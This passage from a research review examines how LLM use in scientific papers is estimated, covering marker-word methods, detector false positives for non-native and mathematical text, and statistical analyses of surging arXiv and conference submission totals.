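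When writers avoid a few words known as signs of AI, estimates based on only those words fall, but estimates based on hundreds of words change much less. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common English words in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words became markedly more common, and another 71 rose in frequency and then dropped. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, so a researcher who counted only that word would conclude that AI use had declined.

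Gray therefore tried to choose marker words that the publicity had not affected. But one of them, "pivotal", is in a group of words that Geng and Trotta found were used less often after April 2024. This probably had little effect on Gray's estimate for 2024, because authors had written many of that year's journal articles before the words became famous.

Words that LLMs use less than people do may remain useful as markers for longer. "Is" and "are" have been getting less frequent in arXiv abstracts since ChatGPT's release, and Bekkerman and colleagues found 199 words in decline, including "good" and "happen". Gray points out that an author can easily search for "delve" and replace it, but would find it harder to put missing words back naturally.

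### Newer LLMs

In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had LLMs from four companies rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts that predate ChatGPT. The newer LLMs had largely dropped "delve" and "intricate". When asked for titles, several of them favoured "via" and "beyond". Both words rose clearly above their earlier trend in real arXiv titles only from 2025.

Some trends in word use have reversed. "Together" became less common in abstracts and then rose quickly, which fits older LLMs disfavouring the word and newer ones favouring it. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then fell almost back to its earlier trend. Every LLM tested except GPT-5 nano favoured it, so the researchers suggest that authors may have switched to that model or similar ones.

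They also fitted a mixture model with a separate share for each LLM, and found that the share of text resembling GPT-3.5's rose and then fell. A mixture model with only GPT-3.5 text as its LLM sample could therefore show a decline in AI use while total use was growing. The shares for individual LLMs are less certain than the total because the LLMs write alike. Classifiers trained to tell apart rewrites by the four companies' LLMs were right only about 60% of the time.

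### Human authors who write like LLMs

Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" spread in unscripted podcast conversation, which no LLM edits. The finding shows that people can pick up LLM vocabulary, but not how much this has affected research papers. Measuring that would require recent papers whose authors certainly did not use an LLM, and such papers are hard to identify.

When people pick up words such as "delve" from LLMs and use them in their own writing, estimates come out too high, because researchers count those words as signs of LLM use. Some people who never use LLMs may avoid such words so that nobody suspects them, which would make estimates too low. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Both may grow as people read more LLM text each year.

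### Differences between countries

Holzwarth and colleagues also estimated LLM use in biomedical papers by the country of the first author's institution. The table shows the share of papers containing at least one of 251 marker words, and the resulting estimates.

| Country | With a marker word, 2022 | With a marker word, 2025 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
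| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Spain | 86% | 97% | 70% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Netherlands | 86% | 95% | 49% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| All mainly English-speaking countries | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% |

In 2022 the share of papers with a marker word was 13 percentage points lower in other countries than in mainly English-speaking ones, and by 2025 the difference had narrowed to one point. Many marker words, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable", are uncommon, and authors with a smaller English vocabulary would seldom have used them without help.

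#### The effect of the starting point

The formula behind these estimates divides the rise in the share of papers containing a marker word by the share that would not have contained one anyway. In mainly English-speaking countries, the second share is small. The published estimate of 37% implies that about 94% of papers would have contained a marker word without LLMs, so LLM use could show in only the other 6%. If the expected 94% were one point lower, the estimate would be 46%, and if it were one point higher, 25%. One-point errors would change the 72% estimate for other countries by less than two points.

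The formula also assumes that nearly every assisted paper contains a marker word. Suppose instead that only 96% do, and that authors in both groups used an LLM for 91% of their papers. With expected shares of 94% and 82%, the observed shares would be 96% and 95%, as in the table. The word counts alone therefore can't rule out equal LLM use in both groups.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that AI use is equal across countries. Spain and the Netherlands had the same starting point, yet their estimates differ by 21 points. Japan started lower than China and has a much lower estimate. Richard She's study, which used a detector instead of marker words, also found AI-generated passages in a much larger share of South Korean papers than of US ones. The size of the difference between countries is uncertain, mainly because the figures for English-speaking countries are very sensitive to small errors.

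#### Translation

Translation is an obvious reason for higher use outside English-speaking countries. It also leaves a stronger trace than polishing, because the LLM chooses every word. In one of the surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues collected, 8% of researchers said they used LLMs to translate their papers, and in another, 40% reported "help with translation". Neither figure is broken down by country, so we can't tell from them how much of the higher use comes from translation.

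*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the marker-word method to Korean, counting parts of words instead of whole words. It found no sign of LLM use in 2023 and a clear rise from the second half of 2024. It estimated that at least 3.5% of abstracts were LLM-assisted in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 16.1% in the first eight months of 2026.

The English abstracts of the same articles changed about a year before the Korean ones. This fits the idea that Korean authors first used LLMs for help with English. But some Korean abstracts changed even though their English versions showed no sign of an LLM, so authors cannot have used LLMs only to translate into English. The Korean marker words, like the English ones, changed as new LLMs appeared.

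### Detectors and non-native English

A detector that mistakes non-native English for LLM text would exaggerate differences between countries in LLM use. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

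Those 18 essays were unusually predictable, which many early detectors treated as a sign of LLM writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, reports that false positives fell greatly when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays. This is good evidence that limited vocabulary caused much of the problem, even though the two groups of writers also differed in age and topic.

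Later tests show that the bias depends on the detector and the language. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three detectors, one of them commercial. Non-native Czech was less predictable than native Czech, because grammar mistakes, which are hard to predict, outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary.

The type of text mattered far more than the writer's native language. One detector, which the researchers trained mainly on newspapers and magazines, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of those by native-speaking children as AI-written, a difference that could be due to chance. But it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

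In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used records from Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works. The records contain the original and professionally edited versions of 135,389 documents by non-native authors. The researchers ran 13 free detectors on the documents from 2018–2022. With the same threshold for every detector, false-positive rates on the originals ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method that scores how predictable each word is.

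Much of that range comes from using one threshold for very different scores. The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Editing reduced false positives from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE, but raised them from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. A detector can therefore wrongly flag polished English as well as unpolished English. Park and colleagues had no documents by native speakers, so they could not measure a gap between native and non-native speakers.

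These tests don't establish how current versions of Pangram and GPTZero treat research papers by non-native authors. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its own detector had a significantly higher false-positive rate for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. If that holds for other detectors, the risk is greater for abstracts and short reviews than for full papers. Pangram flagged no passages in Richard She's sample of 1,000 biomedical papers from 2021, which presumably included many by non-native authors. Pangram is therefore unlikely to have a large bias against them, at least in papers that journals have accepted and edited.

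### Fields with different vocabularies

Marker words also vary by field. Kousha and Thelwall found that "delve" was more common in the arts, social sciences and business, while "underscore" dominated in science and engineering. Gray cites a study in which business abstracts contained more marker words before LLMs than abstracts in most other fields did afterwards. Each field therefore needs its own baseline. A researcher who judged business papers by the rate of marker words in human-written physics papers would wrongly find heavy AI use in papers from 2020.

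Bekkerman and colleagues found the largest changes in vocabulary in computer science and practically none in mathematics. But LLM use is hardest to detect from vocabulary in mathematics, because the papers contain many formulas and standard phrases, which leave fewer places for an LLM's distinctive words to appear.

unslop (2026), which offers a free detector, found a similar pattern in 12,750 arXiv papers. It sampled about 25 papers a month from each of ten fields and used the first version of each paper, so that later revisions could not affect the result. It set the threshold to flag 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022. The table shows some of the results for the year to July 2026.

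| Field | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged, year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Quantitative biology | 3.5% | 56.3% |
| Statistics | 1.8% | 31.3% |
| Astrophysics | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Mathematics | 0.0% | 0.7% |

unslop also reports that about a third of new arXiv papers read as machine-written. The sample has roughly equal numbers from each field, and the ten field figures average 33%. Since arXiv receives far more papers in computer science than in quantitative biology, a third describes the average field better than the average paper.

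The 0.7% for mathematics is about two of the roughly 300 papers in the sample. unslop warns that the detector may be missing AI-generated text in this field, because the study's software removes the equations and the remaining prose is unlike the detector's training text. The detector catches 85% of AI-generated academic text overall, but unslop gives no separate figure for mathematics. If 20% of the mathematics papers were AI-generated, the detector would have caught only about one in 30 of them. The clean result on older mathematics papers can't rule this out, because those papers don't test how much AI-generated text the detector misses.

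### A detector for mathematical text

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested whether detectors can recognise AI-generated mathematics. They took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021. For each passage, they gave an LLM the rest of the paper and had it write the missing part. They then trained separate detectors on three versions of the passages: the LaTeX source, which is the code that authors write to typeset formulas; the text that software extracts from a PDF; and an image of the page, which is the version the SnapJudge detector uses.

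The table shows how many passages from five leading LLMs each detector caught. Except in the rows marked "own labels", the researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of human passages.

| Detector | Input | Proofs detected | Other paragraphs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open version of EditLens | Extracted text | 0% | 25% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | Extracted text | 32% | 69% |
| Pangram 4, new threshold | Extracted text | 66% | 87% |
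| Pangram 4, own labels | LaTeX | 36% | 80% |
| Pangram 4, new threshold | LaTeX | 88% | 91% |
| SnapJudge | Image | 92% | 93% |
| Huang and colleagues' LaTeX detector | LaTeX | 94% | 96% |

AI-generated mathematics is recognisable, but detectors built for ordinary prose miss much of it. Extracting text from a PDF scrambles the formulas, which helps explain why Pangram did worse on extracted text than on LaTeX. Formulas help the LaTeX detector, since removing them sharply reduced its success. The detectors don't seem to rely on mathematical errors, because they also caught most of the AI-generated proofs that another LLM judged correct.

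SnapJudge had an advantage in this comparison because its training examples came from the same LLMs and the same kind of task as the test. When the researchers trained a smaller version without text from one of the LLMs and tested it on that LLM's text, its detection rate for proofs fell from 88% to 81%. The new threshold for Pangram is also imprecise because it is based on only 3,000 human passages, and 0.1% of 3,000 is just three passages.

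#### AI-generated mathematics on arXiv

Huang and colleagues then ran their LaTeX detector on one random proof and one other random paragraph from each paper in a sample from arXiv. In mathematics, the share flagged rose from almost nothing before 2023 to 17.6% of proofs and 23.1% of other paragraphs in August 2026. At the stricter threshold they used for this test, the detector flagged fewer than one in 10,000 passages from before ChatGPT, so false positives cannot explain the rise.

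These figures are shares of passages, while unslop's 0.7% is a share of whole papers. If every mathematician had an LLM write a fifth of each paper, about a fifth of passages would be AI-generated, but a detector that scores whole papers might flag no papers at all. The periods also differ, since unslop averaged over a year in which use was growing quickly. Both differences probably contribute to the gap, but a large part of it is likely due to unslop missing AI-written mathematics, given how poorly general detectors did on proofs. Very low use is also implausible because many mathematics preprints disclosed AI use that month, although not all of that use affects the wording.

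SnapJudge does not solve the problem of polishing. Huang and colleagues' detectors labelled between 17% and 42% of LLM-polished peer reviews as AI, even with a threshold that flagged only one in 20,000 human passages. The researchers therefore trained another set of detectors with a separate label for polished text. In tests, these rarely labelled polished reviews as AI-generated but often labelled them as human.

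On real arXiv papers, the new detectors labelled at most 1.1% of passages as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues conclude that authors now commonly go beyond polishing. They may be right, but 1.1% is suspiciously low, because many researchers say in surveys that they use LLMs to edit. The training examples for polishing came from a single instruction to improve fluency and clarity, while real authors may go through several rounds of edits. Huang and colleagues wrote most of their own paper's first draft, had Claude polish it and then revised the result. They also wrote some passages in Chinese and had Claude translate them.

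## What submission totals can and cannot show

Detectors work poorly on mathematical text, but anyone can count how many mathematics papers appear on arXiv each month. Submission totals don't depend on wording, so changes in vocabulary or in LLMs don't distort them. However, they include every paper submitted, whatever tools people used to produce it. A rise in the total is evidence of AI use only if other causes can't explain it.

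### Growth at arXiv and at conferences

arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* chart counts new submissions, so revised versions of older papers don't add to the total. Writing on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The count took about eight years to double and then almost doubled again in two.

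Large computer science conferences have grown quickly too. Kim and colleagues give totals for ICML and for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Boos (2026) collects figures for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML 2025 in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*.

| Venue | Period | Submissions | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | September 2016 to September 2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | 10% |
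| arXiv | September 2024 to September 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 | 40% |
| ICML | 2023 to 2025 | 6,538 to 12,107 | 36% |
| ICML | 2025 to 2026 | 12,107 to 24,661 | 104% |
| ICLR | 2024 to 2025 | 7,262 to 11,603 | 60% |
| NeurIPS | 2024 to 2025 | 17,491 to 21,575 | 23% |
| CHI | 2023 to 2026 | 3,182 to 6,730 | 28% |

ICLR kept growing after 2025. Pangram screened 19,490 submissions to the 2026 conference, 68% more than the total for the year before.

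Biology and medicine look different. Stein (2026), in *Preprints as research record*, puts submissions to bioRxiv and medRxiv together at over 6,000 a month, but gives no recent figure to compare this with. Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author at open-access repositories "across the board". But *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), from openRxiv, which runs both servers, reports that they are "yet to see the kind of deluge other archives are experiencing", though it adds that AI-assisted submissions are increasing.

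### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) reported in 404 Media that moderators had previously decided case by case whom to limit. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the rule, points out that rejected submissions count towards the monthly limit.

Boboris explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could produce separate papers, and moderators restricted only those who were well above it. Nobody knows what that limit is now that people can use AI tools. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

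arXiv also objects to the quality of many papers. In the statements Gault quotes, it reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more "salami papers", which split one study into several articles, and more dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small proportion of authors for submitting many low-quality papers and using up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people do.

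arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). September and October both had 22 weekdays, so extra working days don't explain the increase from September. But the record doesn't prove that the cap had no effect, because October's total might have been higher without it.

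### Two breaks in arXiv's growth

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) looked for breaks, or dates when arXiv's growth rate changed. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data, ran the statistics, made the figures and wrote the first draft. Contaldi chose the questions and reviewed the analysis. The draft took under four hours and about 60 exchanges with the agent. Contaldi estimates the same work would have taken at least a working week without it.

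The model uses the logarithm of the monthly count, N, because growth by a constant percentage forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln N = a + b·t + Σ c·(years since each break) + month effect + w·ln(weekdays / 21.75) + error

Here t is time in years, b is the growth rate before any break, and each c is the change in that rate at a break. If b is 0.086, submissions grow by 9% a year, since e to the power 0.086 is 1.09. If c is 0.062 at the first break, b + c is 0.148, and growth rises to 16% a year.

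The month effect gives each calendar month its own offset, which removes regular seasonal peaks. Months also vary in length from 20 to 23 weekdays. Contaldi estimated w at 0.87, so a month with 23 weekdays gets about 13% more submissions than one with 20. Two breaks fixed at April 2020 and April 2021 account for the surge in submissions during the pandemic and the drop that followed.

Contaldi fitted this model to the months from January 2010 and tried every possible month for further breaks. Adding a break always brings the line closer to the data, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) includes one:

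BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + p × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 201 months, each additional parameter adds 5.3 to the BIC, so a break is worth including only if it reduces the errors enough to outweigh the increase.

Allowing one break after the pandemic lowered the BIC by 83, which means the squared errors fell by more than a third. The best-fitting date for the break was between October 2022 and February 2023, and submissions grew about 16% a year afterwards. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that interval, so a researcher who stopped the analysis here could easily credit it with the change.

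Adding a second break lowered the BIC by a further 41 and moved the first break to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. The second break fell between December 2025 and February 2026, and it stayed there when Contaldi left out the record month of September 2026. Contaldi considers the second break robust but concedes that the data can't separate the first from the recovery after the pandemic.

Simple year-on-year comparisons support this. Submissions from January to September grew by 11% in 2023, 18% in 2024, 17% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. From 1997 to 2022, annual growth averaged 10% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, so only the 2026 figure is far outside the usual range.

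### Growth outside computer science

To separate the growth of AI research from growth elsewhere, Contaldi removed every paper whose authors had listed it in any computer science category. The table compares each group's growth from January 2022 to November 2025 with the change afterward. Every group except the first excludes these papers.

| Papers | Growth per year, 2022 to November 2025 | Above that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 | Growth, January–September 2026 |
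|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24.2% | 5.5% | 33.0% |
| All other papers | 8.1% | 17.1% | 27.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | 26.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| Economics | 15.9% | 17.2% | 33.9% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | 12.3% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% | −3.4% |

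Until late 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew at about arXiv's historical rate. In cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, the number grew 47% a year. Contaldi concludes that the first break came entirely from the boom in AI research, and that the second was separate and occurred mainly in other fields. The second break followed the release in late 2025 of LLMs designed to work independently for long periods.

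The counts show that computer science caused the first acceleration, but not why submissions in that field grew. Liang and colleagues found the most LLM text in computer science, so its growth could come partly from people using LLMs to write more papers and partly from more people studying AI.

Astrophysics provides better evidence about the effect of early LLMs. Saad and Ting estimated that over half of astronomy papers from 2025 were AI-assisted, but astrophysics submissions grew by only 7.5% a year until late 2025. Evidently, many authors can use LLMs for writing without producing many more papers.

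Contaldi goes slightly too far in saying that early LLMs had no detectable effect on submission volume outside computer science. A search for a single break in each field's submissions found one in September 2024 for astrophysics, December 2024 for economics and May 2025 for statistics. These dates suggest that growth in some fields was already picking up before the releases of late 2025, though they don't rule out a later jump, because a single break fitted to gradually accelerating growth can fall before the steepest part.

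The change was sharpest in mathematics, where submissions rose 108%, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The 26.5% in the table is much lower because it averages ten months, and most of the rise came at the end. Year-on-year growth was near 15% in February 2026, then reached 32% in May, 46% in June and July, and 79% in August. Mathematics accounted for 62% of the increase outside computer science between the two Septembers.

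### Why growth does not follow surveyed use of agents

The fields that use agents most did not grow the most, although that might be expected if agents caused the second break. In a survey that Contaldi cites, adoption of a popular coding agent by February 2026 was highest among economists and social scientists and lowest among mathematicians.

Contaldi thinks the explanation is whether an agent can do a field's central work. A proof needs no laboratory, telescope or patients, so a mathematician with a capable LLM may be able to finish a paper much sooner. An experimental physicist can have an agent write the analysis code but must still wait for the data.

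The effect of agents on a field's output depends on both the share of researchers who use them and how much more each user produces. Suppose that 10% of mathematicians use an agent and triple their output, while 40% of economists use one and produce 25% more. If everyone previously wrote equally often, the number of mathematics papers rises by 20% and the number of economics papers by 10%, even though a larger share of economists use agents.

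Differences within fields give this explanation some support. Between September 2025 and September 2026, submissions grew by a factor of 2.9 in differential geometry and about 2.4 in number theory, but only 1.6 in numerical analysis and in optimisation, the most computational areas. In high-energy physics, year-on-year growth in theory papers rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. But both kinds of paper were about 15% above their earlier trends, so Contaldi calls that comparison inconclusive.

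The survey may also have missed relevant AI use. A mathematician who develops a proof in an ordinary chat window does not count as a user of a coding agent, and the survey figures stop in February, just before growth in mathematics sped up. Abrishami found a jump in mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use between April and August, which fits the timing of the rise in submissions much better. Finally, arXiv received only 418 economics and finance papers without a computer science listing in September 2026, so its totals may be a poor measure of how much economists write.

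### More authors or more papers each

arXiv blames prolific submitters for much of its workload. To test whether they also explain the growth in mathematics, Contaldi compared the author lists from September 2025 and September 2026. The number of papers depends on three quantities:

papers = distinct authors × papers per author / authors per paper

The division is necessary because a paper with three authors appears in three people's totals.

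| Mathematics | September 2025 | September 2026 | Effect on papers | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | × 1.64 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | × 1.14 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | × 1.11 | 15% |
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | × 2.08 | 100% |

The three effects multiply, so Contaldi used their logarithms, which add. The 67% for distinct authors is the logarithm of 1.64 divided by the logarithm of 2.08, or 0.49 / 0.73.

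Contaldi concludes that prolific submitters were not the main cause of the increase. The number of people with more than five mathematics papers in the month rose from three to 53, but none had more than 12. Together they contributed at most 636 papers, or 15% of the additional 4,258.

This is consistent with arXiv's complaint about moderators' time. Dietterich was talking about low-quality submissions across all fields, including rejected ones, and a weak paper can take longer to assess than a good one. The public records also list authors but not the account that submitted each paper.

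#### Active authors are not new authors

The 67% refers to people who posted a paper in one particular month, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from more people writing mathematics papers. Suppose that 12,000 mathematicians each write one single-author paper a year, spread evenly over the months, so that about 1,000 of them post a paper each month. If they all start writing two a year, six months apart, about 2,000 post each month, with one paper each. The decomposition would attribute all of the growth to more authors, although nobody new had joined.

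A rough calculation shows that this could have happened in mathematics. If about 43,000 people each appear on a paper at random times, once every 4.7 months on average, about 8,270 of them appear in a given month, with an average of 1.11 papers each, which matches the figures for September 2025. By September 2026, the monthly total of author names on papers had risen by 87%. If the same 43,000 people had appeared on papers 87% more often, about 14,100 of them would have appeared that month, with an average of 1.21 papers each. The observed figures were 13,536 and 1.27.

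This shows that we can't tell from the two Septembers whether many new authors joined or existing authors wrote more. It doesn't establish that no new people joined, because real authors don't all write at the same rate. Counting distinct authors over a whole year, and checking how many had posted before, would help to distinguish these explanations.

#### How many papers the cap could stop

Contaldi also used the author lists to work out the largest effect the October cap could have. The cap could have blocked a paper only if at least one of its authors was on three or more papers that month, which was true of 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026. The real effect would be much smaller, because an author with three papers has to hold back only one, and a co-author can submit that one instead.

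### More papers with a single author

Papers with one author increased much faster than papers with several. The table compares January–September 2026 with the same months of 2025, again without papers listed in computer science.

| Field | Single-author papers | Papers with several authors | Share with one author, 2022–2025 | Share with one author, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +70% | +33% | 28.8% | 37.7% |
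| Condensed matter physics | +71% | +13% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Quantitative biology | +44% | −9% | 11.7% | 16.9% |
| Experimental particle physics | +28% | +6% | 23.6% | 19.9% |

Total submissions in quantitative biology fell, so a general rise in submissions cannot explain why single-author papers increased there. Contaldi included experimental particle physics as a control because its submissions showed no break in 2025 or 2026. The share of single-author papers in that field shows no lasting change. The control is imperfect because single-author papers grew faster than others in 2026, although they had fallen by 11% the year before.

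The shift could reflect agents doing work for which researchers would once have needed a student or colleague, or an influx of people who have no collaborators. arXiv's records don't include career stage, so Contaldi could not tell who wrote the additional papers. In mathematics, the share of single-author papers began to rise around September 2025, shortly before the agent releases that Contaldi links to the second break. The rise could plausibly have begun anytime from July to November, so the timing is only weak evidence against the link.

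### Other explanations for rising totals

**Growth of AI as a subject** could raise submissions even if nobody used AI to write. Excluding papers listed under computer science removes most of this effect, but a physics paper about neural networks may not be listed there. A stricter test would classify every abstract by topic and exclude AI papers in all fields. This explanation is already weak for mathematics, because differential geometry grew much faster than optimisation, which has closer ties to machine learning.

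A rebound from the pandemic can make ordinary growth look fast. If submissions normally grow by 9% a year, fall 10% below that trend in 2022 and return to it in 2024, they grow by about 15% a year between 2022 and 2024. Researchers can test for a rebound by extending the earlier trend and checking whether the totals rise above it. arXiv's totals were 2–5% below the trend in 2023, so a rebound may explain much of the early growth. But a rebound can't explain why they were 9–12% above the trend in 2025 and around 30% above it in 2026.

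Cross-listing inflates counts for individual fields because authors can list one paper in several categories. Contaldi's ten groups outside computer science add up to 22,559 papers for September 2026, but only 19,649 papers had no computer science listing. Counting each paper once, under its main category, avoids this problem. Contaldi did this for areas of mathematics, all of which grew, so cross-listing can't account for the doubling. Cross-listing among fields outside computer science doesn't inflate the 17% excess there either, because that figure also counts each paper once.

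Category counts can differ a lot depending on which papers are included. Gault reports that submissions to arXiv's computer science category grew sixfold in two years. According to Avasthi, the sixfold growth was only in cs.AI, the artificial intelligence subcategory. But Contaldi's figures imply that papers listed in cs.AI only doubled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period in 2026. The difference may be because arXiv counted only papers with cs.AI as their main category, while Contaldi counted every paper listed there.

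New conference tracks can also increase submission totals. ICML 2026 received 743 submissions to its position paper track. Without them, the total is 23,918, still 3.7 times the 2023 total, so the track accounts for very little of the increase. The NeurIPS comparison is less reliable because Boos does not state whether both totals cover the same tracks. Comparing only main-track submissions from year to year would remove this problem.

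#### Resubmitted papers

Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so one paper can count several times in submission totals. Of the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, 73% were rejected or withdrawn.

Suppose that authors write 10,000 new papers for each round of conferences, that conferences reject 75% of submissions, and that authors resubmit 60% of the rejected papers to the next round. Submissions per round, S, then settle at about 18,200, the solution to S = 10,000 + 0.75 × 0.60 × S. If authors begin to resubmit 80% of rejected papers, the total rises by 37% to 25,000, even though the number of new papers stays the same.

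A researcher could measure resubmission by matching titles and texts across conferences. ICLR has a public record of rejected papers, so a researcher could check how many of them appear at later conferences, but that record doesn't show how many ICLR submissions had already been rejected elsewhere. Resubmission should affect arXiv's monthly total less, because authors normally upload a revised paper as a new version of the existing entry, and the total excludes new versions.

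#### Changes in moderation

Stricter moderation can lower a total even when authors write as many papers as before. Cohen (2026), director of the social science preprint server SocArXiv, describes in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* how the server turned away papers about AI models for about three months starting in November 2025. A drop in such papers during those months would not be evidence that authors were writing fewer of them.

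arXiv's total is vulnerable in the same way because it includes few rejected papers. Contaldi retrieved 39,267 posted papers for September 2026, so at most about 1,100 of the 40,363 submissions could be papers that moderators never released.

arXiv became stricter during the period when growth accelerated. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for careless use of LLMs. These rules should have reduced submissions, so they can't have caused the rise, though they may have hidden part of it.

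More of the excess in submissions may be hidden in computer science, because arXiv's rule on review papers applies only there. arXiv announced the rule a month before the period in which Contaldi measured the excess. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that reviews and position papers made up about 8% of computer science papers in 2025. If the rule had kept all such papers out, computer science submissions would have been about 15% above trend without it, instead of 5.5%. The 15% figure is close to the 17% for other fields.

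This is an upper limit, since authors can still post reviews that a journal or conference has accepted, but it weakens Contaldi's claim that the second break mostly bypassed computer science. Settling the matter would require arXiv to publish monthly counts of all submissions, including rejected ones, or researchers to exclude review papers from the counts for both periods.

### A study that credits ChatGPT

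In *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and SocArXiv between January 2016 and August 2025, and dated the acceleration in submissions to ChatGPT's release. They conclude that LLMs have sped up submissions, especially in fields that already relied on computing, but warn that their evidence does not prove this.

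They modelled the monthly number of submissions, Y, with straight lines that could shift and change slope at two dates:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂G + β₃(t × G) + β₄C + β₅(t × C) + β₆P + error

G is 0 before the June 2020 release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 1 after it. C is 1 after ChatGPT's release, and P is 1 during the pandemic, from March 2020 to June 2021. β₅ is the change in slope after ChatGPT's release. It was +477 for arXiv, +30 for bioRxiv, +18 for medRxiv and +2.4 for SocArXiv. The SocArXiv estimate has a standard error of 4.6, so it is indistinguishable from zero, but Qi and colleagues report significant increases on all four servers.

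They also estimated β₄ for arXiv at −42,045 and interpreted it as a short-term drop after ChatGPT's release. A drop of that size is impossible, since arXiv received only 20,569 submissions in September 2024. The coefficient is the shift at t = 0, not at the release. If t counts months from the start of 2016, ChatGPT was released at about t = 84, where the shift is −42,045 + 477 × 84, or about −2,000.

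The same sum for August 2025 (t = 116) is about +13,300 submissions a month, nearly half of the 27,692 papers arXiv received in October 2025. But Contaldi found that the 2025 totals were only 9–12% above the long-term trend.

One reason for the difference is that Qi and colleagues fitted straight lines to a total that normally grows by a percentage each year. At 9% a year, a monthly total of 10,000 rises by 900 in a year, and a total of 20,000 rises by 1,800. In a model made of straight lines, the larger rise counts as an acceleration, even though the growth rate has not changed.

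The design also can't rule out most of the other explanations. Qi and colleagues fixed the break dates in advance, so the model could not place a break in mid-2022. Their single term for the pandemic can't represent both the surge and the slump that followed. They mention seasonal controls, but the published equation contains none.

The volume model also combines all fields, so it can't separate the effect of LLM use from the growth of AI research. In the study's own data, the AI-related share of arXiv papers rose from under 5% before ChatGPT to nearly 20% by mid-2025. If the number of other papers had stayed the same, a rise from 5% to 20% would have increased the total by 19%.

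The time between an author's successive preprints shortened on several servers at once, which Qi and colleagues consider stronger causal evidence. But they also found that the average number of authors on an arXiv paper rose from 4.8 to 6.0. When teams grow, each person can appear on more papers, which shortens the time between their preprints even if nobody works faster.

They acknowledge that the pandemic and changes in server policies make it hard to establish a cause, and recommend two tests. One is to pretend that LLMs appeared in 2018 and see whether the model still shows an effect. The other is to compare fields that were heavily exposed to LLMs with fields that were not. In Contaldi's comparison, which resembles the second test, the number of papers outside computer science grew at close to its usual rate for most of the three years after ChatGPT's release.

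## Whether authors who adopt AI publish more

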